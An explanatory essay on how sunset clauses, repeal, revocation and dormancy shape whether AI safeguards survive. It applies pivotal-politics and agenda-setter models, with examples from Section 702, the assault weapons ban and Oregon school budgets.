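# Default Settings and the Burden of Action in AI Oversight

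## What does it mean for a safeguard to continue by default?

A law continues by default if it stays in force until Congress votes to end it, rather than expiring on a fixed date unless Congress votes to keep it. The American National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 contains a provision of each kind. It created the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a federal programme that supports AI research and coordinates it across agencies. Under the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), that programme ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress extends it. The Act also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, a duty to support standards for trustworthy AI and a framework for managing AI risks. That duty, in another section of the Code, has no end date, so it remains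 law until Congress ends it.

A safeguard is a rule, duty or body meant to keep a risky activity or power in check. For AI, safeguards include laws that bind developers, presidential orders to federal agencies, AI companies' published policies on their own conduct, and oversight bodies, which examine, test or report on what others do. Each safeguard has a default, which is what happens to it if nobody acts. The legal scholar Gersen (2007) wrote in *Temporary Legislation* that permanent and temporary laws "differ only in their respective default rules", and added that the difference is large in practice because it takes a legislature so much effort to act at all.

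### The terms

The burden of action is the work, votes or signatures needed to depart from the default, and it always falls on someone in particular. In 2030 it will fall on whoever wants the AI Initiative to continue, while for the NIST duty it falls on whoever wants to end the duty. A sunset clause ends a law or body on a set date unless someone renews it by actively deciding to keep it in force. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison expected that in doubtful cases legislators would limit the life of laws so as to require, in the words of the convention's records, "renewal instead of repeal".

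The fallback is the state of affairs that returns if nobody renews a safeguard. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Congress did not renew the ban, and the fallback was the earlier federal law, under which Americans could buy those guns again.

A safeguard can stop working in four ways, and the differences between them matter for who had to act:

- Lapse is the end of a measure because nobody renewed it. The assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004, although, as Gersen notes, members of Congress had proposed making it permanent.
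- Repeal is a legislature's decision to end a law. Congress repealed the first federal bankruptcy act in 1803, two years before the act's own sunset date.
- Revocation is the withdrawal of an order by the office that issued it. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI, ended this way: the notes to the U.S. Code record that a new order revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office.
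- Dormancy is the state of a body that exists in law but lacks the money, members or leadership to do its work. During President Obama's first term the Federation of American Scientists wrote of the federal privacy board that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board", though the statute creating it was in force.

The bankruptcy act shows that a sunset clause does not rule out repeal. It only makes repeal less worthwhile, since opponents can wait.

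### How the United States makes and unmakes a law

A bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber can enact it anyway. President Trump vetoed the defence act that contains the AI Initiative, and Congress enacted it this way. Each stage is a veto point, where a person or vote can stop the decision.

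Bills face an extra hurdle in the Senate, where members may debate them for as long as they like. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that no motion allows a simple majority to end this debate. Blocking a bill this way is called a filibuster. Ending debate requires a vote called cloture, which takes 60 of the 100 senators. Most bills can face at least two filibusters, one on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. The Brennan Center's *Filibuster Explained* therefore treats 60 votes as the real minimum for passing legislation. Nominations and certain budget measures need only a simple majority. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009. Greene (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, that they disagree about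 whether to change the rule. Unless they change it, they will need at least four Republican votes for an ordinary bill.

With every seat filled and everyone voting, a new law requires 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president, or 279 people. Forty-one senators can stop it. A bill to renew an expiring safeguard needs the same votes as a bill to repeal a permanent one, so the 60-vote threshold favors whichever outcome is the default, whether that means more regulation or less. Elbridge Gerry made a version of this argument in the First Congress, during a debate about whether a tax law should expire. He warned that without a sunset clause, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

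Congress handles funding separately. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme or says how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation is the law that lets an agency draw money from the Treasury, usually for one fiscal year starting on 1 October. Yearly appropriations expire by default, and the bills that provide them face the 60-vote threshold like other bills. The budget measures exempt from that threshold are a special type called reconciliation bills.

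### Four instruments

A law with a sunset clause is the clearest case of a safeguard that ends by default. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions of the 119th Congress* describes such provisions as parts of a law that lapse at a deadline "absent further legislative action". Congress included a sunset clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal agencies. A company commitment is an AI company's promise about its own conduct, often made in a safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for and handles severe risks. A permanent statute is permanent only in the sense that it has no end date.

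| Instrument | If nobody acts | Who can end it | How many must agree | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a sunset clause | It ends on the set date | Nobody needs to; Congress can also repeal it early | To let it lapse, none. To renew or repeal it: a House majority, 60 senators and the president | Those who track the date |
| Executive order | It stays in force, even under a new president | The sitting president; in some cases Congress | One person, if the president acts | Readers of the Federal Register, where a revoking order must appear |
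| Company commitment | It stays on the company's books | The company | Its management or board, and nobody outside unless a law or contract says so | Anyone who compares the old text with the new; a quiet breach may be visible only to staff |
| Permanent statute | It stays in force | Congress | A House majority, 60 senators and the president | Anyone who follows votes in Congress |

The counts apply if the president signs. Courts can also strike down a statute or an executive order, but someone has to bring a case and show a legal flaw.

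Three of the four instruments continue if nobody acts, but they are not equally hard to end. Ending a permanent statute takes 279 people. Ending an executive order takes one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes that a later president can generally revoke any earlier order he or she disagrees with. The Congressional Research Service lists three reversals of an order on the notices that federal contractors must give workers about their rights, in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each within weeks of a new president from the other party taking office. A company commitment is easier still to end, since the company can rewrite it without asking anyone. Knowing that a safeguard "continues by default" is therefore of little use without also knowing how many people it takes to stop it, and whether they are the people it restrains.

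Notice matters because nobody will take up a burden they don't know about. Revoking an executive order is at least a public act, because executive orders must be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains. A lapse is less noticeable than one might expect. In 2020 the House told its Clerk to build a database of the expiry dates of all federal programmes. The Clerk of the House (2021) replied that conceptual and methodological problems made an authoritative list hard to compile, and that two other congressional offices had run into the same difficulty. Unlike a famous law, a minor reporting duty may have nobody tracking its end date.

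### The legal default and the practical default

The NIST duty has no end date, but the section that creates it authorises money only for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, rising from $64 million to $93.7 million. The duty continued after September 2025 because the end of an authorisation of money is not a sunset clause. Funding can also continue. House rules generally require that appropriations go to programmes a law has already authorised, but Congress routinely funds programmes whose authorisations have expired. *Congress Should Slay These Zombie Programs*, by the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, cites a July 2025 Congressional Budget Office count which found that 1,326 authorisations had expired before fiscal year 2025 began, and that Congress still appropriated about $500 billion that year for the activities they covered. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has lacked an authorisation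 since 2008. The Council, which campaigns against government spending, presents this as a scandal, but it is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a safeguard to last, since a programme with a working staff and a place in last year's budget can continue after its authorisation expires.

A safeguard can also be permanent in law but stop working in practice, and for oversight bodies this is the more worrying case. A permanent body still needs an appropriation every year, members and a head. Each of these is a small, recurring burden of action, and it often falls on officials who may not want the body to work. Even a bill that would make the US AI testing centre permanent creates it "Subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor.

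Federal advisory committees have both a legal default and a practical one. Under a 1972 statute, each committee ends after two years unless another law sets a different term or the committee is formally renewed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes this rule as perhaps the first federal example of the sunset idea. When Congress created a committee of outside experts to advise the president on AI, it exempted that committee from the two-year rule through a clause at the end of the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. The clause reversed the legal default but not the practical one, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the members. If a secretary appointed nobody, the committee would still exist in law but would have no members to hold a meeting.

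A board with a quorum, the smallest number of members with which it may lawfully act, can fail before its last member leaves. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and a quorum of three. Travis LeBlanc, a former member, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that with fewer than three members the board cannot conduct business at the board level. A president who wants to stop that work needs only three empty seats and does not have to ask Congress to repeal anything.

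### The power and its watcher

The power that a safeguard restrains also has a default, which may differ from the safeguard's. One of the privacy board's subjects is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant and can incidentally collect Americans' messages. Congress gave that power an end date. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that national security powers tend to grow and become entrenched in the executive branch, and that an end date is a useful check because it forces Congress to debate them again. The board's statute has no end date. If nobody acts, the power expires but the board remains, so both legal defaults favour restraint.

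In practice, nearly the opposite happened in 2026. President Trump had pushed out the board's three Democrats the year before, and by April it had only one member. Special rules for periods without a quorum still allowed it to issue a staff report. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the report largely praised Section 702, and civil liberties groups denied that it counted as the board's work.

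A procedural vote to extend Section 702 failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, as CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported. Democrats were objecting to the president's choice of a new intelligence chief, which had complicated the renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). The House then left for a recess without passing even a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported on 11 June. Section 702 lapsed the next day, although Congress had passed no law to end it.

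Collection continued despite the lapse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the programme's scope in yearly certifications, and that the law allows collection to continue until the latest one, approved in March, expires. Without a renewal, the same surveillance would therefore go on for months. This made the lapse easier to tolerate, and may be part of why Congress could let it happen. In mid-November supporters were still trying to attach a renewal to the yearly defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, attacked the plan as a way around the incoming Democratic majority, which would probably have demanded reforms.

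Congress has also set up the opposite arrangement, in which oversight expires while the power it checks continues. In 1978 it created the independent counsel, an outside prosecutor for cases against senior officials, under a law that would expire after five years unless renewed. Congress renewed the law several times and then let it lapse, while the offices those prosecutors investigated needed no renewal to continue. An AI safeguard with a sunset clause is usually in the same position as the independent counsel. American AI companies don't need a vote in Congress to keep training larger models, so when such a safeguard lapses, the activity it restrained continues.

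## Why does the side that has to act so often lose?

People who want to change a federal law must win at every veto point, so their opponents can stop them by winning at just one. Suppose a bill has to pass five: a House committee, the House floor, the Senate vote to end debate, the Senate's final vote and the president's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each, and the chances are independent, it becomes law only 33% of the time, even though its supporters are favoured at every stage. The true odds are better, since a bill that does well in the House tends to do well in the Senate too. The calculation also treats lawmakers' decisions as random. A better model starts from whose consent a bill needs and what those people want.

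### The gridlock interval

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built such a model in the 1990s and called it pivotal politics. Krehbiel describes the theory as "unabashedly elementary by contemporary modeling standards" in *Pivotal Politics*, his chapter in Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2008). The theory assumes that the possible policies on an issue lie along one line, for instance from the loosest regulation to the strictest. Each lawmaker has a favourite point on the line and prefers whichever policy is closer to it.

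Magazinnik, in the lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describes lawmaking as a sequence of moves. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the existing policy alone. The filibuster pivot in the Senate then decides whether debate on the bill can end. A pivot is a lawmaker whose vote decides whether a coalition is large enough to succeed. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

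Brady and Volden, in *Revolving Gridlock*, find the pivots by lining up the hundred senators from most liberal to most conservative. The 41st senator and the forty to their left can block any move in the conservative direction. The 60th senator and the forty to their right can block any move in the liberal direction. An existing policy between these two senators, in what political scientists call the gridlock interval, stays where it is even when a majority would like to move it. A president's veto widens the interval. A conservative president needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto of a liberal bill, so the interval then runs from the 41st senator to the 67th. Under a liberal president, it runs from the 34th to the 60th. The interval is narrower if the president is more moderate than the senator whose vote would decide an override, because a bill then needs to satisfy only the president,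 not that senator.

The interval will be wide in 2027. The 56 Democratic senators will need 67 votes, including eleven Republicans, to pass an AI law over President Trump's veto. The 44 Republicans will need sixteen Democrats to end debate on repealing an AI law that Democrats support. Magazinnik notes that even a party that controlled Congress and the presidency would face this problem unless it had 60 reliable senators.

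Brady and Volden use the minimum wage to show how long a policy can stay in the interval. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps from $2.30 an hour to $3.35. President Carter asked Congress to postpone the step due in January 1980, but it did not. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency, the Senate still had enough liberals to filibuster a cut, but far too few to override a veto of an increase. The wage stayed at $3.35 through the 1980s. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, a majority but seven short of the 60 needed.

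Meanwhile, inflation was reducing what the $3.35 minimum wage could buy, so the policy weakened without anyone repealing it. The same could happen to a permanent AI law that covers only models above a fixed size, if developers learn to build dangerous models below that size. Its supporters would then be the ones who had to act. The minimum wage eventually lost so much value that it fell outside the interval, and Congress raised it under the first President Bush.

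Krehbiel's model mainly predicts that Congress passes fewer important laws when the interval is wide. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, report that earlier tests had found only weak support for this. They separated landmark laws that involve a conflict between liberals and conservatives from those that do not. When the interval was wide, Congress passed fewer of the ideological laws, as the model predicts, but more of the others. AI oversight could fall into either group. A licensing rule for companies is a familiar left-right fight, while a duty to publish test results might not be. The model is therefore a better guide to AI safeguards that the parties already disagree about.

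### Renewal is a vote on the fallback

In Krehbiel's model, the existing policy continues if a bill fails. A temporary law expires unless it is renewed, so the policy that matters is the fallback, the permanent policy that would replace it. Oh (2015) concludes in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that "renewal does not depend on the temporary policy itself" but on whether certain key lawmakers, including the 60th senator, the president and the median member of the House majority, can accept the fallback. If the fallback lies inside the gridlock interval, nobody can move policy away from it, and the law expires through ordinary gridlock.

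Suppose a scale of AI oversight runs from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). The median legislator, who drafts the bill, is at 5, and so is the current law. A bill needs the consent of two pivots, at 3 and 7. If the law is permanent, it stays at 5, because the pivot at 3 would refuse anything stricter and the pivot at 7 anything looser.

Now suppose the law expires and the fallback is 0. The pivot at 3 is three steps from the fallback but only two from the law, so it accepts renewal at 5. The pivot at 7 prefers renewal even more strongly. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) gives the general rule that a lawmaker facing a fallback of 0 is better off with any policy up to twice their favourite point. The pivot at 3 would therefore accept anything up to 6.

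An election might replace this pivot with somebody less interested in oversight, while leaving the median legislator and the other pivot where they were:

| Favourite point of the lower pivot | Strictest law that pivot would accept instead of 0 | Expiring law at 5 | Permanent law at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Congress renews it at 5 | Stays at 5 |
| 1 | 2 | Congress renews it only at 2 | Stays at 5 |
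| 0 | 0 | It lapses | Stays at 5 |

(At exactly 2, the pivot at 1 is indifferent, and the example assumes that an indifferent lawmaker says yes.)

The permanent law survives all three cases because the new pivot cannot weaken it without the consent of the pivot at 7. The expiring law has the same content and the same support from the median legislator, but its strength depends on how one lawmaker views having no oversight at all. In the middle row, Congress renews the law but keeps less than half of the original oversight. Oh counts such cases as renewals and treats the change in content as a separate question. People who track AI safeguards also need to check both whether a law was renewed and how its content changed.

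Some elections can still weaken a permanent law. Suppose the whole legislature moves three steps towards zero, so that the median is at 2 and the pivots are at 0 and 4. The law at 5 is now outside the gridlock interval. The pivot at 4 would accept any law between 3 and 5, so the median legislator can cut the law by two points, to 3, but no further. An expiring law would lapse and lose all five points, because the pivot at 0 would refuse to renew it in any form.

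The result would be different if the fallback were stricter than the law. Suppose an expiring federal law exempted AI developers from a demanding set of permanent rules. When the law expired, oversight would increase, and the developers would be the ones who needed 60 senators to extend it. Whether advocates of oversight should oppose or welcome a sunset clause therefore depends on which rules would apply after the law expires.

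Oh also points out that people act on what they expect. A company that expects an audit duty to lapse next year has little reason to hire auditors this year, so a sunset clause can weaken a law before it expires. To estimate the chance of renewal, Oh proposes looking at how legislators voted on the original law and how the key lawmakers have changed since. For legislators who were not in office then, one can predict a vote from the past votes of similar colleagues. This method can't be applied mechanically to an AI law that passed inside a large defence bill, because a vote for that bill may not reflect a member's view of AI.

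The line also leaves out how a law comes to be permanent or temporary. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model bargaining in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next round, while the bargainers' preferences change over time. They find that people disagree more often than they would if the starting point were fixed, and that even people with similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. A pivotal legislator who would accept a strict AI rule for five years during a crisis may vote against a permanent one for fear of never being able to remove it. Some permanent laws in a comparison like the one above would therefore never have passed.

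### The arithmetic of survival

The line example shows one renewal. Over decades a law faces many, and a permanent law faces a small risk of repeal every year. Let *r* be the yearly chance that Congress repeals a permanent law. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and its chance of surviving *T* years is:

(1 − r)^T

Let an expiring law come up for renewal every *k* years, with a chance *q* of success each time. In *T* years it faces *T*/*k* renewals, so its chance of surviving them all is:

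q^(T/k)

The two laws are equally durable when these expressions are equal. The number of years then cancels out, which leaves:

q = (1 − r)^k

With a hypothetical 3% risk of repeal each year, a permanent law has a 54% chance of surviving twenty years. A law that expires every five years, also a hypothetical figure, needs four renewals to survive that long, counting the one due in year twenty. Its chance of surviving is 66% if each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, and 41% if each has an 80% chance. The two laws are equally likely to survive when each renewal has about an 86% chance.

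For a law with a five-year term, an 80% chance of renewal is equivalent to a 4.4% risk of repeal every year. With the same 3% yearly repeal risk, a law with a one-year term needs a 97% chance of renewal each time to match a permanent one, while a law with a ten-year term needs only 74%. The required chance is higher when repeal is rarer, so at a yearly risk of 1%, a five-year law needs a 95% chance of renewal. A permanent law well inside the gridlock interval should have a very low *r*, so a law with a sunset clause would need almost certain renewal to match it.

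The formula leaves out the chance that Congress repeals an expiring law early, as it did with the first bankruptcy act. Adding a repeal risk of 1% a year lowers the 66% to 54%, the same as for the permanent law. The extra risk is probably small in the last year or two before an expiry date.

Congress sometimes lets a law lapse and then passes it again, which raises the odds that it lasts. If Congress quickly revives half of the laws it fails to renew, an 80% chance of renewal effectively becomes 90%, and the chance of lasting twenty years rises from 41% to 66%. Even when a law is revived, the gap can do harm. A reporting duty may resume without damage after three weeks, but an oversight body whose staff have found other jobs may take years to recover.

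Renewals are also not independent of one another, since the same senators may vote on several of them. Suppose half of all expiring laws are certain to be renewed each time, and the other half have only a 60% chance. The average chance is 80%, but 56% of the laws survive twenty years, compared with 41% if every law had an 80% chance. Most of the survivors are laws that were certain to be renewed. A long record of renewals is therefore good evidence that the key lawmakers dislike the fallback, but weak evidence that a new and more controversial law will do as well.

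Finally, the formula counts a law as surviving whether Congress renews it at 5 or at 2, and even if the body it created has no staff.

### The power of whoever writes the proposal

So far the median legislator has drafted the bill, but in practice the drafter could be a committee chair, a party leader or an agency. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies what happens when only one group, called the agenda setter, can make proposals and everyone else must accept or reject them unchanged. The setter in the paper is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that a majority of voters will approve. If voters reject the proposal, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The further the fallback is below what the median voter wants, the more the setter can get, because voters will accept a budget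 that is too big in order to avoid one that is far too small.

Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters fear being left with it, and the more expensive a replacement the department can get them to approve. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one.

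The same effect appears on the oversight line. Suppose the drafter at 5 is replaced by a committee chair who wants oversight at 8, while the pivots stay at 3 and 7. If the law is permanent and at 5, the chair can do nothing, because the pivot at 3 would block any increase. If the law is about to expire and the fallback is 0, the chair can offer 6 and the pivot at 3 will accept, so the sunset clause makes the law stricter. If the fallback were 2, say because of an older and weaker statute, the same pivot would accept no more than 4. A modest fallback under an expiring law therefore makes a lapse less harmful but, with the pivots in these positions, also makes a strong renewal less likely.

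Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar conclusion about sunset laws, though they said it went beyond their formal model. In 1976 a bill in Congress would have required every federal programme to justify itself from zero at least once every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal suggested that it could raise spending on popular programmes, because an agency could make its committee choose between a generous budget and no funding. They thought this most likely if the committees had too many reviews to write alternatives of their own.

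Oregon's school budgets provided a test of the theory. A district needed its voters' approval to spend more than a legal maximum, which was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. In many districts the maximum was zero. This maximum was the fallback if voters said no, so the consequences of a "no" vote depended on accidents of local history six decades earlier. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) describes earlier estimates in which accounting for the fallback clearly improved predictions of school spending. The district, as the setter of the proposal, was in the strongest position where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open.

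Those voters sometimes held out before giving in. Among 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971, 69 passed a budget on the first try, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. In some districts, failed votes closed the schools for several months. Ladha and colleagues call such closures very infrequent but say they prove the threat was real. They also found that voters seemed to overlook much of the state aid their schools would receive anyway, and so thought the fallback was worse than it was, which helped the setter.

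Oregon later changed the fallback so that, from 1987, a district whose voters refused a new budget could spend at least as much as in the previous year. According to Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is the best evidence here, because the rule changed while the schools and most of the voters stayed the same. The pattern is not universal, though. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

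Oregon's schools are only a partial comparison for AI oversight. Nearly everyone in Oregon wanted the schools to open, so a fallback of zero threatened nearly everyone. A fallback of no AI oversight threatens only lawmakers who want some. The pivot at 0 loses nothing under that fallback and can wait. A sunset clause helps supporters of oversight when the lawmakers they need dislike the fallback, and helps opponents when at least one of those lawmakers would be happy with it. The lapse of Section 702 in June fits this reasoning. The surveillance could continue for months anyway, so a threat to let the law expire carried less weight than its supporters might have hoped.

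Agenda control includes the power to propose nothing. If the person who decides what reaches the floor prefers the fallback, an expiring law can lapse even though every pivotal voter would have voted to renew it. Gersen observes that temporary laws shift agenda control from the majority that passes them to a later one. Legislators who write an AI law with a five-year term are therefore giving their bargaining position to a future committee chair they can't yet identify.

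Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, go further and question how much the fallback matters. In their model the setter can make several proposals in a row, and each one that passes becomes the fallback for the next vote. When the issues are varied enough, there is always some package that both the setter and a majority prefer to the current one. By drawing on different majorities from one vote to the next, the setter can reach its favourite outcome from any starting point. At each step a majority correctly foresees where the series is heading and prefers it to what would follow a refusal.

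This contradicts the single-line example, in which the starting point largely decides the result. The conditions are demanding, however. The setter usually lacks this power when a decision has only one or two dimensions, and the result requires that no individual can veto the outcome. The setter is also stronger when there is a deadline than when negotiations can go on forever. In practice, the work of Ali and colleagues implies that a setter gains by tying a narrow question to other issues or to local spending. Supporters of Section 702 tried this with the defence bill in November, and the AI Initiative became law the same way. An isolated bill to renew a small AI safeguard probably works like the single-line example. The same text inside a must-pass bill may get through without the support of any particular pivot, if someone who controls the package wants it there.

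### Are legislators like pension savers?

Defaults also affect people who face no veto points. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices and found that they chose an option more often when it was described as the existing arrangement. They found similar behaviour in real decisions about health plans and pensions. The median member of the main pension fund for American university staff had never changed how they divided their savings.

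Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea measured a larger effect in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). They studied an American company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its pension plan and began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. Participation among recently hired staff rose from about 37% to 86%, though the plan's terms were otherwise the same and either choice took very little work. Most automatically enrolled employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked.

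Laws survive for different reasons than employee defaults do. An employee who stays with a default could opt out by filling in a form, without anyone else's agreement, but puts the task off or takes the default as a recommendation. A senator who fails to change a law has often tried hard to do so. In the line example, no lawmaker is attached to the existing policy, and all of them know the options and vote for the one they prefer. The permanent law still survives in every row of the table because of the number of people who must agree to change it. If the median legislator's consent were enough, Congress would renew the expiring law at 5 in every row too, since the median is at 5 throughout.

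Expiring laws also help distinguish the two explanations. In the pension study, people who did nothing kept what they had, but when legislators do nothing about a law with a sunset clause, a policy that everyone is used to ends. Sunset clauses would hardly matter if legislators were mainly attached to the familiar, because they would renew whatever they had. If voting rules were the main obstacle, even familiar laws would lapse when a pivot preferred the fallback. The assault weapons ban lapsed after ten years in force, and Section 702 after eighteen. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but both fit the voting-rule explanation.

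Some temporary laws do become permanent. In *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, Eyal-Cohen (2021) traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, then grew in scope and size until it was very hard to repeal. She links this to legislatures' difficulty in resisting status quo bias. Subsidies may also last because their recipients know exactly what they would lose and can pay lobbyists to protect it. An AI safeguard has few such defenders, because most of the people it protects are unaware of it, while the companies it restrains know what it costs them. It would therefore be risky to assume that a temporary safeguard will become permanent just because some temporary subsidies have.

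The pension findings carry over better to decisions that one person makes. A president can leave an old order in force for years because nobody on the staff has a reason to reread it, and a company can keep a safety policy for the same reason. This inertia is weak protection, since it ends as soon as the safeguard gets in the way of something the president or the company wants. Inertia can do more harm than good when the safeguard needs a routine decision to keep working. For example, a commerce secretary with nothing against the AI advisory committee could leave it empty by not getting round to the appointments.

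## What is the case for making laws expire, and does the evidence support it?

American legislators put expiry dates on laws before independence. By the mid-1770s, Gersen writes, most colonial legislatures had committees that reported on temporary laws due for renewal. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In the First Congress, James Madison won a sunset clause for a law on import duties, and Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina thought nearly every statute should have one. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, quote Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should expire after nineteen years.

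In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first sunset laws for state agencies in general. Under such a law, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews it and votes to keep it. By 1982, 36 states had adopted these reviews. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey, cited by Underhill and Ayres, that twelve states had since given them up.

Congress also uses expiry dates in tax law, for reasons that have little to do with checking whether a policy works. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, counts fewer than two dozen minor tax provisions that were due to expire in the early 1990s, and more than a hundred a decade later. Congress's budget rules include the cost of a tax cut only over a limited number of years, so a cut that expires early looks cheaper. The official ten-year cost of the 2017 tax law was $1.5 trillion, but it would have been $2.2 trillion without the law's sunset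 clauses.

Gersen and others argue that expiry dates help lawmakers correct mistakes, make them review old laws, shift power from the president to Congress, and help disputed bills pass. These claims rest on different evidence, and some apply to AI safeguards much better than others.

### Correcting mistakes

Lawmakers usually know least about a risk when they first legislate on it, and they may also be frightened. Gersen argues that a temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. His main case is the laws Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he concludes that temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks. AI is such a risk, and a testing rule written for today's models could be useless or harmful in five years. Having to vote again would give the legislature an occasion to fix it.

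Kysar replies that sunset clauses seldom give lawmakers better information. To set a sensible date, they would have to know in advance which parts of a law are doubtful and how long it will take to resolve those doubts, and she thinks they usually can't. When the date arrives, pressure from interest groups often keeps them from using what they have learned. Congress also makes and enforces its own procedures, so nothing prevents it from renewing a law without reviewing it.

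An expiry date doesn't produce evidence by itself. When Congress banned assault weapons for ten years, it separately told the Attorney General to study the ban's effect on violent crime and drug trafficking. It could have ordered the same study for a permanent ban. Similarly, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Congress should make the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act permanent and review it through ordinary hearings and amendments, as it does with a related law on reporting cyber incidents that has no sunset clause (CNAS, 2026).

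But Gersen and Kysar disagree less on AI than their general positions suggest. Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Much AI regulation is experimental, since nobody yet knows which tests predict harm. Her objections are strongest against laws that Congress makes temporary to get around its budget rules, and a duty to test AI models costs the Treasury too little for that motive to matter. Her point about lobbying still applies, because the regulated companies will care about every renewal.

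### Forcing a review

Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding in the *Federalist Papers*, a series of essays supporting the Constitution. He expected the limit to make Congress debate the army regularly and vote on it publicly, and he expected the opposition to use each debate to warn the public. Gersen illustrates the idea by comparing one permanent law that raises military spending by 10% a year with a series of yearly laws that do the same. Spending is equal in both cases, but supporters of the yearly laws have to assemble a majority every year.

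Gersen also has doubts about this argument. A later Congress might well repeal a law that plainly harmed the public, even without an expiry date. Legislators might also examine a law less carefully at renewal than they did the first time.

The best-documented modern example of an expiring law is Section 702, the foreign surveillance power that lapsed in June. Lauenroth (2025) argues in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that its repeated renewals improved public debate and the law. Before the 2024 renewal, the government declassified an unprecedented number of court opinions, internal policies and assessments of how officials searched the data. Congress then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve the Federal Bureau of Investigation's searches for Americans' messages, and barred political appointees from the approval process. It also ordered audits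 and ended nearly all searches for evidence of ordinary crimes.

Lauenroth measures the debate by counting articles with "Section 702" in the title on Lawfare, a website about national security law. He found five in 2018 and 27 in 2023. Congress had renewed Section 702 in January 2018, and it was due to expire at the end of 2023, so the count compares the year after a renewal with the year before a deadline. The difference suggests that attention rises as a deadline approaches, but not that a law with an expiry date gets more attention overall than a permanent one would. Reports that FBI staff had misused the data also account for some of the interest in 2023.

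Lauenroth concedes that leaks, internal investigations and reports of abuse, rather than expiry dates, started the main surveillance debates of this century. The history of Section 702 supports this. Congress renewed it in 2012 without major changes. The next year Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance, and at the following renewal Congress added privacy protections. Congress faced a deadline both times, but only the later renewal followed a major disclosure. The expiry date probably helped reformers by giving them a bill to amend, though they had to wait more than four years for it.

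If that pattern holds for AI, an expiring AI law will get a useful review only if someone has been collecting evidence before it expires. For Section 702, the privacy board supplied some evidence in a detailed 2023 report, but by the next renewal, in 2026, the board was down to one member.

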